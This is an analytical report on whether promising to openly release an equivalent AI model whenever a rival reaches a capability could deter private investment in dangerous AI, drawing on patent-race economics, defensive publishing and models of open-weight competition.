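# Matching open release as a deterrent to private investment in dangerous AI capabilities

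## What a promise of matching release is

Matching release means openly publishing an AI capability because a competitor has reached an equivalent one. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or designing proteins. A developer, a funder or a government could promise matching release in advance, and the promise would act as a deterrent. Companies spend heavily on reaching a capability first partly because they expect to sell it for a while without competition. If they expect a free equivalent to follow soon, the spending looks less attractive.

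An AI company that slows down may lose its lead to one that does not. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A promise of matching release is meant to reduce that gain.

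### The parts of the promise

The matcher makes the promise, hoping to deter private investment by the rival. The trigger is the observable event that obliges the matcher to release, such as the rival selling a model that passes a stated test or an outside laboratory confirming what the rival's model can do. The lag is the time between the rival reaching the capability and an open equivalent becoming available, while the matcher notices the capability, builds the equivalent and publishes it. During the lag, the rival collects exclusive profit, which is what a developer earns only because nobody else offers the same capability.

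The promise also has to specify what the matcher will publish. It could publish a working model by releasing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It could publish the training code, or describe the method in a paper, and leave others to pay for the training. Or it could publish only results. For example, if the capability is finding flaws in software, the matcher could publish repairs and keep the model private. The rival could then no longer profit from those flaws, but it could still profit from the ones it finds next.

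People often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. Elon Musk used the term when his company xAI released its Grok 2.5 model in August 2025, and Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, explained it as covering both code and weights. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reported more exactly that xAI had published only the weights, which makes Grok 2.5 an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and information about its training data, so that others can study how its makers built it and build something similar. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat open weights as partial openness, on a scale from fully closed to fully open. A matcher can give the rival's customers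 an alternative by releasing weights alone, but releasing code and methods also helps other developers build the next model.

### How it differs from other policies

Matching release is conditional, unlike a policy of publishing everything at once. Gan models an ideal form of the unconditional policy, in which every lab publishes each finding immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the race ends. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under full and immediate publication, they slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, and the same progress takes 69 months. The inputs are assumptions from a scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the figures. Gan adds that publication delays and private research each bring back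 part of the race. A matching release always comes with some delay, and the rival never has to publish anything, so matching could produce at most part of that slowdown.

Some developers openly release only models well behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day), which leaves the leader's exclusive profit on its newest model untouched. Reformers worried about misuse want to keep open models that far behind as a precaution. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* disagrees, arguing that banks, security teams and suppliers of biological materials can also reduce the risks, not just the developer that controls access. A matcher can't choose how far behind to stay, because it has promised to release at its rival's level.

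A promise to stop is also conditional, but it leads to the opposite action. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment described "if-then commitments": if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published frameworks along these lines. These frameworks commit a developer to holding back its own model in response to that model's capabilities, whereas a matcher responds to someone else's model by openly releasing one.

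### Deterrence and the patent race

Deterring someone means changing what they expect to gain or lose from an action so that they decide against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability would cost a rival $2 billion to develop and would earn $150 million for every month in which nobody else offers it. If the rival expects to be alone for two years, it expects to earn $3.6 billion and invests. If a matcher promises to release an open equivalent within six months and the rival believes it, the expected income drops to $900 million and the project would lose money. But if the rival thinks the matcher has only an even chance of following through, it expects to earn $2.25 billion on average and still invests.

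Economists have studied a similar calculation in models of the patent race, in which several firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes most of the prize. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces this literature to Loury and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz. In the model in *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each choose how much to spend, and the more a firm spends, the earlier it finishes on average. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own success rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, so a firm that spends more improves its chances partly by reducing everyone else's. Because firms ignore this loss to the others, each spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, and too many firms enter. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes a related gap between private and public interest, in which a firm values winning the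 whole prize but society gains only from getting the discovery sooner.

Firms also drop out of patent races, and a matcher hopes to produce the same behavior. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can make a follower quit at once, provided that the follower cannot overtake and that both firms would lose money by staying in to the end. It also showed that a firm that could bind itself to continue its research no matter what could drive out the leader, even from behind. If the firm cannot bind itself, the leader has no reason to believe the threat, and stays. A matcher's promise must likewise be a credible threat, one that the matcher would still want to carry out, or would be forced to carry out, when the time came.

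### Four conditions

The promise deters only if the matcher can see the trigger, can produce an equivalent, and is willing to release it. The rival must also be investing mainly for exclusive profit.

Even a model's own developer has difficulty telling whether it has the capability that would trigger a matching release. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses tests of whether a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A model may fail such a test but show the ability after better prompting or further training, or it may pass because it has memorized similar tasks. A matcher has to make the same judgment from outside, perhaps about a model that the rival has not yet put on sale. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that could each hold back from racing. They find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer new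 capabilities stay hidden before deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before the other can respond.

To produce an equivalent, the matcher must keep its own research close to the rival's, so it is to some extent racing too. The developers most willing to release their work may also be the least able to match. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, a developer opens its work when its gains from outside contributors and reputation exceed what openness adds to its strongest competitor's position. Developers far behind the leaders meet this condition more easily, because the leaders have little to learn from them.

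Openness also does not pay for itself quickly. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to estimate what owners gain and lose by opening their models. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs in the same period, and longer-term considerations were central to owners' choices. A commercial matcher would need either long-term returns or an outside obligation to release. A government or a charitable funder would be less exposed because it does not depend on income from selling models.

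Finally, whether the promise deters a rival depends on why the rival wants the capability. A manufacturer that wants a model to run its own factories may not mind if others get one too, so a promise of matching release would give it little reason to stop. States may want to be alone in having a capability for reasons other than profit. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser of a race between states can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing hurts less, so both states have less incentive to win. A matching release would have a similar effect without the theft, but neither would do much to deter a state that wants the capability regardless of who else has it.

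### When the capability is dangerous

In this report, a capability is dangerous if it can harm people outside the company that develops it, whether through deliberate misuse or an accident, including a loss of control over the AI system. The developer bears only part of that harm. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future earnings, but each of three racing labs considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and ignores losses to the public. Because developers do consider their own profits, a deterrent that threatens those profits could influence them even when concern for outsiders does not.

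Publishing a harmless capability costs the matcher money and gives the public something useful. If the capability is dangerous, publishing it also makes it available to people who would misuse it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo that training, as the Carnegie Endowment primer warns. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models AI releases when software patches take time to reach the machines that need them. In that model, public release leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which everyone must keep advancing just to maintain their position, while a temporary gap in capability leaves people better off. A prompt matching release would close that kind of gap.

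A promise that works does outsiders no harm, because the rival never builds the capability and the matcher never publishes it. If the rival builds the dangerous capability anyway, the matcher must either break its promise or release an equivalent to everyone. The promise is only as credible as the matcher's willingness to make that release.

### Partial versions

No AI developer or government appears to have made the full promise, with a trigger tied to a rival's progress and a commitment to publish an equivalent. xAI has made a narrower one. It opened Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (TechBriefly, 2026) reports that Musk confirmed the pledge in February 2026, and describes a pattern of opening older models once their successors are stable. A competitor with a newer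 model has little to fear from such a release, because xAI follows its own schedule and opens models it has already replaced.

Supporting open weights in general is different from promising to answer a particular competitor with a particular release, and it is more common. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others backed an open letter in favor of open weights. It also notes Anthropic's absence from the list.

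People disagree about how even ordinary open models affect competition. A common view is that they intensify the race between developers, but jessicata (2024), in the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, guessed that they do not and may even dampen it. There is no full promise of matching release to observe, so the evidence has to come from cases that share some of its parts, including the publication of gene data in the 1990s and the spread of open-weight models since 2023. The question in each case is whether a free equivalent, or the prospect of one, weakened the private race, sped it up or made it more secretive.

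## How matching changes the profit from a better model

A free AI model limits what a company can charge for a better one, because customers will pay only for the difference. jessicata's LessWrong post of May 2024 builds a small economic model on this. An AI model that cost x to train is worth f(x) dollars a day to each customer. The best open model cost x, and one company sells a closed model that cost a larger amount, y. Customers can use the open model for free, so the company can charge each of them up to f(y) − f(x) a day. With n identical customers over m days, it takes in nm(f(y) − f(x)).

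The calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI, which jessicata considers small next to revenue. It also leaves out competition between closed developers. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero. In practice, jessicata argues, companies avoid this by specializing in different areas, such as programming, so it makes sense to treat each as a monopoly in its own niche.

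### Open models that stay behind and open models that overtake

The better the open model, the less the company earns. But a company that already sells one model and is considering another cares about how much the new one would add. If the new model costs z to train, it brings in nm(f(z) − f(x)), while the old one brings in nm(f(y) − f(x)). The new model therefore adds nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on x.

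Suppose the open model is worth $2 a day to a customer, the company's current model $5 and its next model $8. The company can charge only the difference between its model's value and the open model's, so upgrading raises its price from $3 to $6. If the open model's value rises to $4, those prices fall to $1 and $4. The company earns less either way, but upgrading still adds $3. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a parallel result for spending on safety. In its model, open-weight models give customers an alternative but don't change how much providers invest in safety.

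The result no longer holds if the open model will overtake the company's current one. Suppose the open model stays at $2 for the first 100 days of a 360-day period and then jumps to $6. If the company keeps its current model, it earns $3 a day from each customer for 100 days and then nothing, for a total of $300. If it upgrades, it earns $6 a day for 100 days and $2 a day for the other 260, for a total of $1,120. The upgrade adds $820, whereas it would have added $1,080 if the open model had stayed behind. The $260 difference is the part of the improvement that customers will soon get for free. A credible announcement of a better open model therefore gives the company less reason to train a better closed one, which is why jessicata thinks open models may dampen the race.

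### Adding a promise to match

In jessicata's example, the open model improves on a fixed date whatever the company does, whereas the timing of a matcher's release depends on the company. To extend the same arithmetic to matching, suppose that the matcher releases an equivalent of the new model L days after the company reaches it, and that the company can charge nothing from then on. A newcomer that starts level with the best open model would have earned its daily profit for m days without matching. With matching, it earns that profit for L days, so its reward falls to L/m of what it was. If the lag is 90 days and the period is 360 days, the newcomer keeps a quarter of its reward.

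Real models lose their value faster than this simple fraction assumes, even without a matcher. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch easily. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from competitors took about four fifths of the lost share. At the rate of decline they estimate, about 7 percent a week, a model in a market of constant size would earn roughly 60 percent of its lifetime income in its first 93 days. A match after 93 days would therefore take away about 40 percent of that income, not the three quarters that L/m implies. But the market was growing so fast that the median frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much money as it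 had at the start, so a match would have cost its owner more than the falling share suggests.

An established company has more to lose than a newcomer. In the earlier example, the company's current model is worth $5 and the open one is worth $2. If the matcher has promised to match only the next model, the company can keep its current model and earn $3 a day for 360 days, or $1,080 per customer. If it upgrades and the match comes after 90 days, it earns $6 a day for 90 days, or $540, and then nothing, because the free equivalent of its new model is also better than its old one. Upgrading would therefore reduce its earnings by $540 per customer, before counting the cost of training.

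The promise is most effective in this case, but only if nobody else triggers the release. If the company expects a competitor to reach the next capability soon, it expects to lose the income from its current model anyway, so it may prefer to get there first and collect the higher price during the lag.

### When a bigger lead adds little

So far the company's profit has been proportional to its lead over the open model. One reader of jessicata's post described a company for which this would not hold. The company wants profit, but it would also prefer not to push AI forward as fast as it can. It holds back while no open model threatens its income, and pushes ahead once open models get close, because otherwise it would go bankrupt. Someone replied that the reader seemed to be assuming that each addition to a company's lead is worth less than the one before, so that the company wants to be just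 a bit better than the open model.

In a second invented example, daily profit is the square root of the company's lead over the open model. The open model is at level 0, the company's current model is at 9 and its next model is at 16. The period is again 360 days. Without matching, the company earns 3 a day from its current model and would earn 4 a day from the next one, so the upgrade would add 1 a day, or 360 over the whole period.

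Now suppose a matcher has already released an equivalent of the current model and promises to match the next one too. The company earns nothing unless it upgrades, in which case it leads by 7 and earns about 2.65 a day until the match arrives. Matching weakens the incentive to upgrade if the lag is shorter than about 136 days and strengthens it if the lag is longer. For example, upgrading earns the company 246 with a lag of 93 days and 463 with a lag of 175 days.

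| Situation | Profit from keeping the current model | Profit from upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1,080 | 1,440 | 360 |
| Promise covers only the next model, lag 93 days | 1,080 | 372 | −708 |
| Current model already matched, lag 93 days for the next | 0 | 246 | 246 |
| Current model already matched, lag 175 days for the next | 0 | 463 | 463 |

Matching lowers the company's best possible profit in every case, but it can give a company that was already ahead a stronger incentive to upgrade. If matching leaves the company's current model earning nothing, the company loses no income by replacing it. A newcomer has no such income to begin with, so matching always reduces its gain from a better model. If a newcomer starts at level 9 alongside the open model and reaches 16, it earns 952 over the period without matching, 246 with a lag of 93 days and 463 with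 a lag of 175 days.

The order in which a matcher acts therefore matters. If it promises to match a capability that nobody has reached yet, rivals keep their current income but would lose it by going further. If it first releases equivalents of what rivals already sell, it destroys that income and may push them to develop the next capability. The measured lag of open models also matters because of the break-even point, since a promise that deters rivals when the lag is three months could backfire when it is six.

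Matching can encourage the company to upgrade only if profit flattens as its lead grows. Let g(x) be daily profit at a lead of x, a the company's present lead, b the lead the next model would add, L the matcher's lag and m the length of the whole period. Once the matcher has caught up with the current model, matching raises the gain from upgrading only if L × g(b) is greater than m × (g(a + b) − g(a)). When profit is proportional to the lead, this would require a lag longer than the whole period. When each addition to the lead is worth more than the last, matching discourages upgrades even more than in the proportional case.

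Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company's profit rises more and more steeply with its models' capability until it has half of the market, then flattens. A typical leading developer has 27 percent of the market. Its share would rise to 46 percent if it moved slightly ahead of equal competitors, and drop to 14 percent if it fell behind by the same amount. On these figures, most leading developers are on the steep part of the curve, where matching is unlikely to spur investment. The concern is greater for a company that dominates its niche.

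They also calculate how quickly open models reduce the income of a company that stops improving its own. If every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would lose about 41 percent of its share a year to open-weight models. The capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved over their sample period, and a narrowing of that size raises the loss to about 66 percent a year.

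### Escaping competition

This increased incentive to innovate is an example of what economists call the escape-competition effect. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) points out that a firm's incentive to do research depends on how much more it earns if it succeeds than if it doesn't. Competition and imitation can reduce its profit in both cases. If they reduce it more when the firm doesn't succeed, the firm has more reason to innovate, even though it is worse off.

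Their model has two firms in each industry, and a firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. When a competitor copies the leading firm, the two are level until the copied firm innovates again, and level firms have the strongest reason to spend on research. A little imitation therefore almost always speeds up growth, but a lot always slows it, and growth falls to zero as copying becomes instant. The exceptions, in which even a little imitation slows growth, occur when customers see the two firms' products as nearly interchangeable. A free AI model that does everything the rival's does nearly meets that condition. If customers still prefer the rival's model for its support or its fit with their software, there is a stronger case that matching spurs innovation.

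The article also cites a 1991 model by Mookherjee and Ray that looks more like matching. In the model, a dominant firm adopts new technology, which then spreads to small competitors at a speed the firm does not control. Faster spread sometimes leads the dominant firm to innovate sooner, to stay ahead of them.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) works out a simpler version in which a firm can be at most one step ahead. When two firms are level, each innovates at a rate of √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, where π is the profit of a firm in the lead and h is the rate at which a firm that is behind can copy the leader without doing research. Δ measures competition and runs from one half, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profit. Level firms put in more effort when competition is stronger, because they earn less by staying level, and less effort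 when copying is easier, because the next lead will not last as long. A matcher has both effects, since its past releases take away the profit from staying level and its promise to match shortens the next lead.

A firm that is behind, by contrast, invests less when competition increases. Catching up would bring it level with the leader, and competition has made that position less valuable. The article calls this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

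To test which effect is stronger, the economists studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The peak was close to the median industry, where profit after financing costs was about 5 percent of sales. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms had similar productivity, as the theory predicts.

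Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The economists therefore looked at changes in competition caused by privatizations, the European single market and the rulings of competition authorities, and found a similar curve. When they used research spending instead of patents and had a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

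This is good evidence that competition can either increase or reduce innovation, but weaker evidence about the effect of a free equivalent. A matching release would drive margins close to zero, which puts it on the falling side of the curve, where more competition reduces innovation. However, none of the British industries faced a competitor that had promised to give its product away, so applying the curve to matching is an extrapolation.

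The threat of competition can have similar effects to competition itself. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007) found that after foreign firms set up new operations in Britain, existing firms patented more and raised their productivity faster in industries close to the technological frontier, but not in industries far behind it. The proposed explanation is that advanced firms can survive a new competitor by innovating, while firms far behind have little hope of doing so. But a matcher, unlike an ordinary entrant, has promised to follow the leader to the next level of capability too, so innovating lets the leader escape competition only for the lag before the matcher catches up.

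### Founders, prestige and governments

Readers of jessicata's post also raised motives that the arithmetic leaves out. One was that people who manage to start a company tend to believe strongly that they can succeed. Poor prospects could take a long time to discourage them, and until then open models would push them to work faster to stay ahead. In the square-root example, if the next model costs 300 to develop, a newcomer loses money when the lag is 93 days and makes money when it is 175. A founder who expects 175 days but gets 93 will lose money, but only after building the model.

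Founders seldom pay for frontier models themselves. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one frontier training run between $100 million and $1 billion, so a founder has to persuade investors, who may be less confident. A matcher's promise probably deters them more than it deters the founder, especially if the matcher has kept such a promise before.

Another reader gave an example of how prestige could speed up releases. Alice has the best open model and wants to keep that position, although she would like AI to progress more slowly. When Bob releases a great open model, Alice releases a better one sooner than she had planned. A matcher can limit this problem by promising to equal its rival and go no further, but it can't control how other open developers respond. Even after a match, a company that wants to attract researchers or impress the public still gets credit for reaching the capability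 first.

Governments are harder to deter. A reader gave the example of a Chinese government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up in AI, so it spends its money on other ways to protect itself from another country's breakthrough. Then someone releases an open model, Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the state of the art, and the government decides to spend much more on AI. Someone replied that a company that is behind could reason the same way. The reader agreed that open models make it easier for both to build a closed model, but answered that they also make the closed model less profitable, which matters much less to a government.

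The same exchange considered how a government would value a lead if it believed that the first country to get far enough ahead wins outright, because that country could then prevail in military and economic competition. Such a government would see little value in a small lead but would pay almost anything for a large one. Matching would deter it only if the open equivalent arrived before the country could get far enough ahead or make use of its lead. An open release three months later could ruin a company's business plan but still leave a state enough time. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that a lead is worth less to a state if others can quickly erase it. This argument applies best to a state that has to hold its lead for a while to benefit from it. A matching release could therefore discourage the leading country while helping the one behind to join the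 race.

Companies benefit from a cheaper start too. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that open models have substantially lowered the barriers to entering the market. Mladenovic and colleagues include this effect in their model of the AI race, where each open release adds to everyone else's progress. A developer's payoff in that model is its own progress minus that of its best competitor. In the square-root example, a newcomer facing a cost of 300 stays out if it expects a match after 93 days, because it would earn only 246. If the matcher's earlier releases have cut the newcomer's cost to 200, it enters and adds one more developer near the frontier.

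### What it costs the matcher to keep pace

A matcher has to keep its research close to the rival's, so it must pay for researchers, computing power and probably an unreleased model of its own before the trigger occurs. It bears this cost even if the promise works and the rival stays away from the capability.

The leading developers in Zhang and colleagues' data each release four to six models a year. If a matcher needed a separate training run for each release, at $100 million to $1 billion per run, it would spend between $400 million and $6 billion a year to match a single rival. The actual cost should be lower, because developers often produce several versions from the same base model. A matcher that had promised to match only one capability could also ignore most releases, but it would still have to fund enough research to remain able to match that capability.

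Little of this money would come back through sales. Most of the revenue from open-weight models on OpenRouter goes to companies other than the developers that host the models. The cheapest host typically charges about a quarter of the developer's price for the same weights.

A matcher also has a commercial incentive to abandon the position it has promised to hold. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company whose competitors keep improving would rather jump ahead of them or fall back than keep pace, and a company slightly behind invests almost nothing. A matcher that fell back would have nothing equivalent to release when the trigger came. If it jumped ahead, it would have an exclusive product to sell, but it would have to give that product away once its rival reached the same level.

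## Publishing to block a rival's patent

A matcher needs a model as good as its rival's to take away the rival's exclusive profit, but a company in a patent race can sometimes do this with an inferior result. A patent gives its owner the sole right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, and a patent office grants one only if the invention is new and not obvious. The office judges both against the prior art, everything already public. A company that expects to lose the race can publish what it has found so far, and the rival's invention may then be too close to the prior art to qualify. Economists and legal scholars have modeled this tactic, called preemptive publication, and have gathered some evidence on whether companies use it.

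### How a publication spoils a patent

Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, gives the example of two firms designing computer chips. Firm A's design is 10 percent faster than the best chip available, which is enough of an advance for a patent, while Firm B's is only 5 percent faster, too little for one. If B publishes its design in time, A's chip is less than 5 percent faster than what is already public, and the patent office can reject it as obvious.

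B's publication must explain the design well enough for a skilled person to make it, but the other requirements are easy to meet. B can publish in its own company journal, without peer review, as long as the public can access it. A US court once accepted a doctoral thesis as a publication because a German library had indexed it. Patent examiners can also combine several publications, so B may only need to supply a missing piece. Parchomovsky expects hindsight to help B too, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an invention was once they have seen it.

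By publishing, B keeps the right to use the technology without paying A for a license. B can also try to patent later improvements. If A has spent more than B on the research, A ends up worse off than B.

### A race with dice

Parchomovsky uses a dice game to work out when a firm would publish. Two firms compete to develop a drug. Each pays $1 to roll a die with a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three, and the number rolled is the size of its advance. Each firm then sees the other's result and decides whether to pay $1 for a second roll. A patent requires a total at least 6 above the prior art, so a firm needs two 4s. The patent earns its owner $20 and the other firm nothing. If a publication blocks the patent, the firms share the market and earn $8 each.

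Suppose A rolls a 4 and B rolls a 1. B can no longer reach 6 and would quit if it couldn't publish, but the option to publish makes a second roll worth buying. If both firms then roll a 4, A has 8 and B has 5, and B can publish its result to leave A only 3 above the prior art. B has a one-in-four chance of ending up in that position and earning $8, so it expects to gain $2 from a roll that costs $1.

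| | Firms cannot publish | Firms can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone gets a patent | 43.75% | 18.75% |
| Chance that a publication blocks a patent | 0 | 25% |
| Research spending by both firms | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Average profit of each firm | $2.875 | $2.125 |

In a quarter of these races, nobody gets a patent even though one firm has done enough research to earn one. The public benefits because anyone can use the published knowledge, usually sooner than if it had appeared in a patent.

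The possibility of publication reduces each firm's profit by about a quarter, but the two firms together spend a sixth more on research because the firm that is behind now has a reason to stay in the race. However, the game starts with both firms already in the race. If each also had to pay $2.50 to set up a laboratory, a firm that expected one competitor would enter only if publication were impossible. A threat to publish could therefore deter newcomers while causing firms already in the race to spend more.

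Parchomovsky also gives one firm a better die, with a two-thirds chance of a 4. Allowing publication then cuts the stronger firm's profit from $6.11 to $4.16, raises the weaker firm's from $2.39 to $2.50, and again increases total research spending. Outside the game, where firms can choose how hard to work, Parchomovsky thinks the leader might either hurry to file before anyone publishes or spend less because it is less sure of getting the patent.

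### Selling silence

When B publishes, the firms earn $16 between them instead of $20. Both would do better if B threatened to publish and A paid it not to. If they had equal bargaining power, A would pay $10, which is the $8 that B could earn by publishing plus half of the $4 that the firms save if B doesn't publish. A could also pay in the form of a cheap license. B would then get a share of the profit by threatening to publish, and the public would have to wait for the patent to see the research.

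Parchomovsky doubts that firms would make many such deals. Companies guard their research closely, and a leader that paid one competitor might hear from many others and be unable to tell quickly who was bluffing. He also draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that secret information is hard to sell, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay for it.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, reply that Arrow's problem does not arise here. B can show the leader a finished article and lose nothing if the talks fail, because it was going to publish anyway. They see other obstacles to a deal. Competition law may forbid it. The leader may file for its patent while the two sides are still talking. B also has to convince the leader that it would really publish, which is doubtful if B still has a good chance of winning the patent itself. And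 if it becomes known that leaders pay, new firms may enter the race just to be paid off.

A commercial matcher would face the same temptation to accept payment for not publishing. In the dice game, a leader keeps $10 if it pays the other firm not to publish and $8 if the other firm publishes. A rival that expects to settle therefore has more reason to invest than one that expects a release. To deter as much investment as possible, a matcher would have to rule out accepting such payments.

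### When the firm behind would rather keep racing

Publishing also damages a patent that the firm behind might still win. Lichtman and colleagues work out when it is worth doing anyway. Let x be the value of the patent if nobody publishes, α the share of that value that would survive a publication, and p the chance that the firm behind still wins. Let v be what that firm could earn from products that the patent would no longer cover. Publishing pays if

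v > p(1 − α)x.

The right-hand side is the firm's expected loss from reducing the value of a patent it might win. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patent is worth $100 million and publishing would destroy 60 percent of that. A firm with a 10 percent chance of winning gives up $6 million on average by publishing, and a firm with a 30 percent chance gives up $18 million. In return, it gets to compete in a market open to everyone, so v is usually small. Publishing therefore makes sense only if the firm has almost no chance of winning the patent.

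Such a firm had another problem under US law at the time. The patent went to the first firm to invent, even if another filed first, and a firm that had already made the invention generally had a year after someone else's publication to file. If a rival had already made the invention, publishing could seldom stop the patent, though the firm that was behind had little to lose by trying. If nobody had made the invention yet, publishing could block the patent, but the firm would give up its own chance of winning it. Lichtman and colleagues conclude that firms behind in a race would rarely publish to spoil a rival's patent.

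Rebecca Eisenberg, a legal scholar, raised the same problem with the US rule in a published response to Parchomovsky. According to *Defensive Publishing* (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008), she added that a publication might speed up the leader's research or help the leader write a patent application that avoids the published material. It might even help prove that the invention was not obvious. Lichtman and colleagues explain that courts treat other inventors' failed attempts as strong evidence that an invention was hard to make, and a firm that publishes a partial result may be documenting its own failure.

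By the same formula, a matcher's promise to give the capability away becomes less believable as its own chance of reaching the capability first and selling it improves.

### Leaders who publish

Parchomovsky suggests that a leader could protect itself by publishing first. US law gave inventors a year to file after their own publication, so the leader could publish, stop worrying about being preempted, and then apply for the patent. It would lose its secrecy, and it would also lose its chance of a patent in countries without such a grace period. Lichtman and colleagues think this defense fails, because the leader's publication would start the one-year filing period without preventing anyone else from publishing.

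They find that a leader may publish for a different reason, to make the other firm quit. In their example, each firm must spend 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects a profit of 25. The other firm has a 40 percent chance and expects 5. The leader then publishes some of its results, which reduces the value of the patent to 70 and raises the other firm's chance to 45 percent. But 45 percent of 70 is 31.5, less than the 35 needed to continue, so the other firm drops out. The leader, now alone in the race, expects a profit of 35.

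Like matching release, publishing to block a patent deters a rival by shrinking the prize. It is easier to make credible because the leader has already published, so the rival does not have to believe a promise. The leader also collects what remains of the prize, whereas a matcher gives its version away.

A publication can also correct a competitor's overconfidence. In another of their examples, the follower thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning when it really has 20 percent. The leader's publication raises the follower's true chance to 30 percent and lowers the value of the patent from 100 to 85, but it also shows the follower its real odds. The follower quits, and the leader's expected profit rises from 45 to 50. A private demonstration could have had the same effect without lowering the patent's value. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* also describes a case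 in which the leader can discourage the follower by not publishing, because the follower draws such pessimistic conclusions from the silence.

### Moving the finish line

A firm may publish even though it still wants the patent. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, point out that publishing raises the standard an invention must meet to be patented, so the race lasts longer. In an earlier version of the argument, *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000) say that a firm that is behind can use the extra time to catch up, while a leader can use it to make the race so expensive that the others compete less hard.

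In the model in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006), a firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back and gives the one that is behind another chance.

In an example with invented numbers, a patent worth $100 million requires four steps beyond the prior art. In each round, both firms spend $2 million, and one of them, with equal probability, completes a step. The leader has completed three steps and the follower two. If the follower publishes its two steps, they become prior art. The leader is then one step beyond the prior art and needs three more, while the follower is level with it and needs four.

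| | Follower keeps quiet | Follower publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning | 25% | 34% |
| Average number of rounds left | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Follower's expected profit | $22 million | $24.75 million |
| Leader's expected profit | $72 million | $56 million |

The follower is still one step behind, but one step matters less in a long race than in a short one. Publishing gains the follower $2.75 million and costs the leader $16 million. If the follower had published earlier, when the leader had completed two steps and it had completed one, its chance of winning would have risen only from 31 to 34 percent. The extra rounds of research would have cost more than that increase was worth. This fits Bar's finding that followers publish when the rival is about to win.

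Bar also finds that patient firms publish more, which makes sense because publishing postpones the prize. Stronger firms sometimes publish to improve their odds, since luck matters less in a longer race. A firm that already profits from a patent may publish to protect those profits.

When firms in Bar's model can choose how much to invest in research as well as whether to publish, they publish as a substitute for investing. In Parchomovsky's dice game, the possibility of publishing leads firms to invest more. One likely reason is that the trailing firm in the dice game has to pay for another roll before it has anything worth publishing, while a follower in Bar's race can publish findings it already has. A matcher is more like the trailing firm in the dice game, because it has to spend money to catch up before it can release an equivalent.

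### What companies do

Henkel and Pangerl conducted 56 interviews between April 2005 and November 2006, mostly in Germany, including 44 with patent professionals at 37 companies. The sample covered all but one of the technology-based companies in Germany's main stock index. They found that 26 of the 37 companies sometimes published inventions to stop others from patenting them. Among the companies that gave figures, the share of inventions published this way ranged from less than 1 percent to 35 percent, with a median between 6 and 10 percent.

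Most of these companies wanted to keep using their own inventions when a patent did not seem worth the cost or a patent office might reject the application. They were not trying to win or spoil a race. Henkel and Pangerl also describe Merck's support for a public database of gene sequences in the 1990s, which had a similar purpose on a much larger scale.

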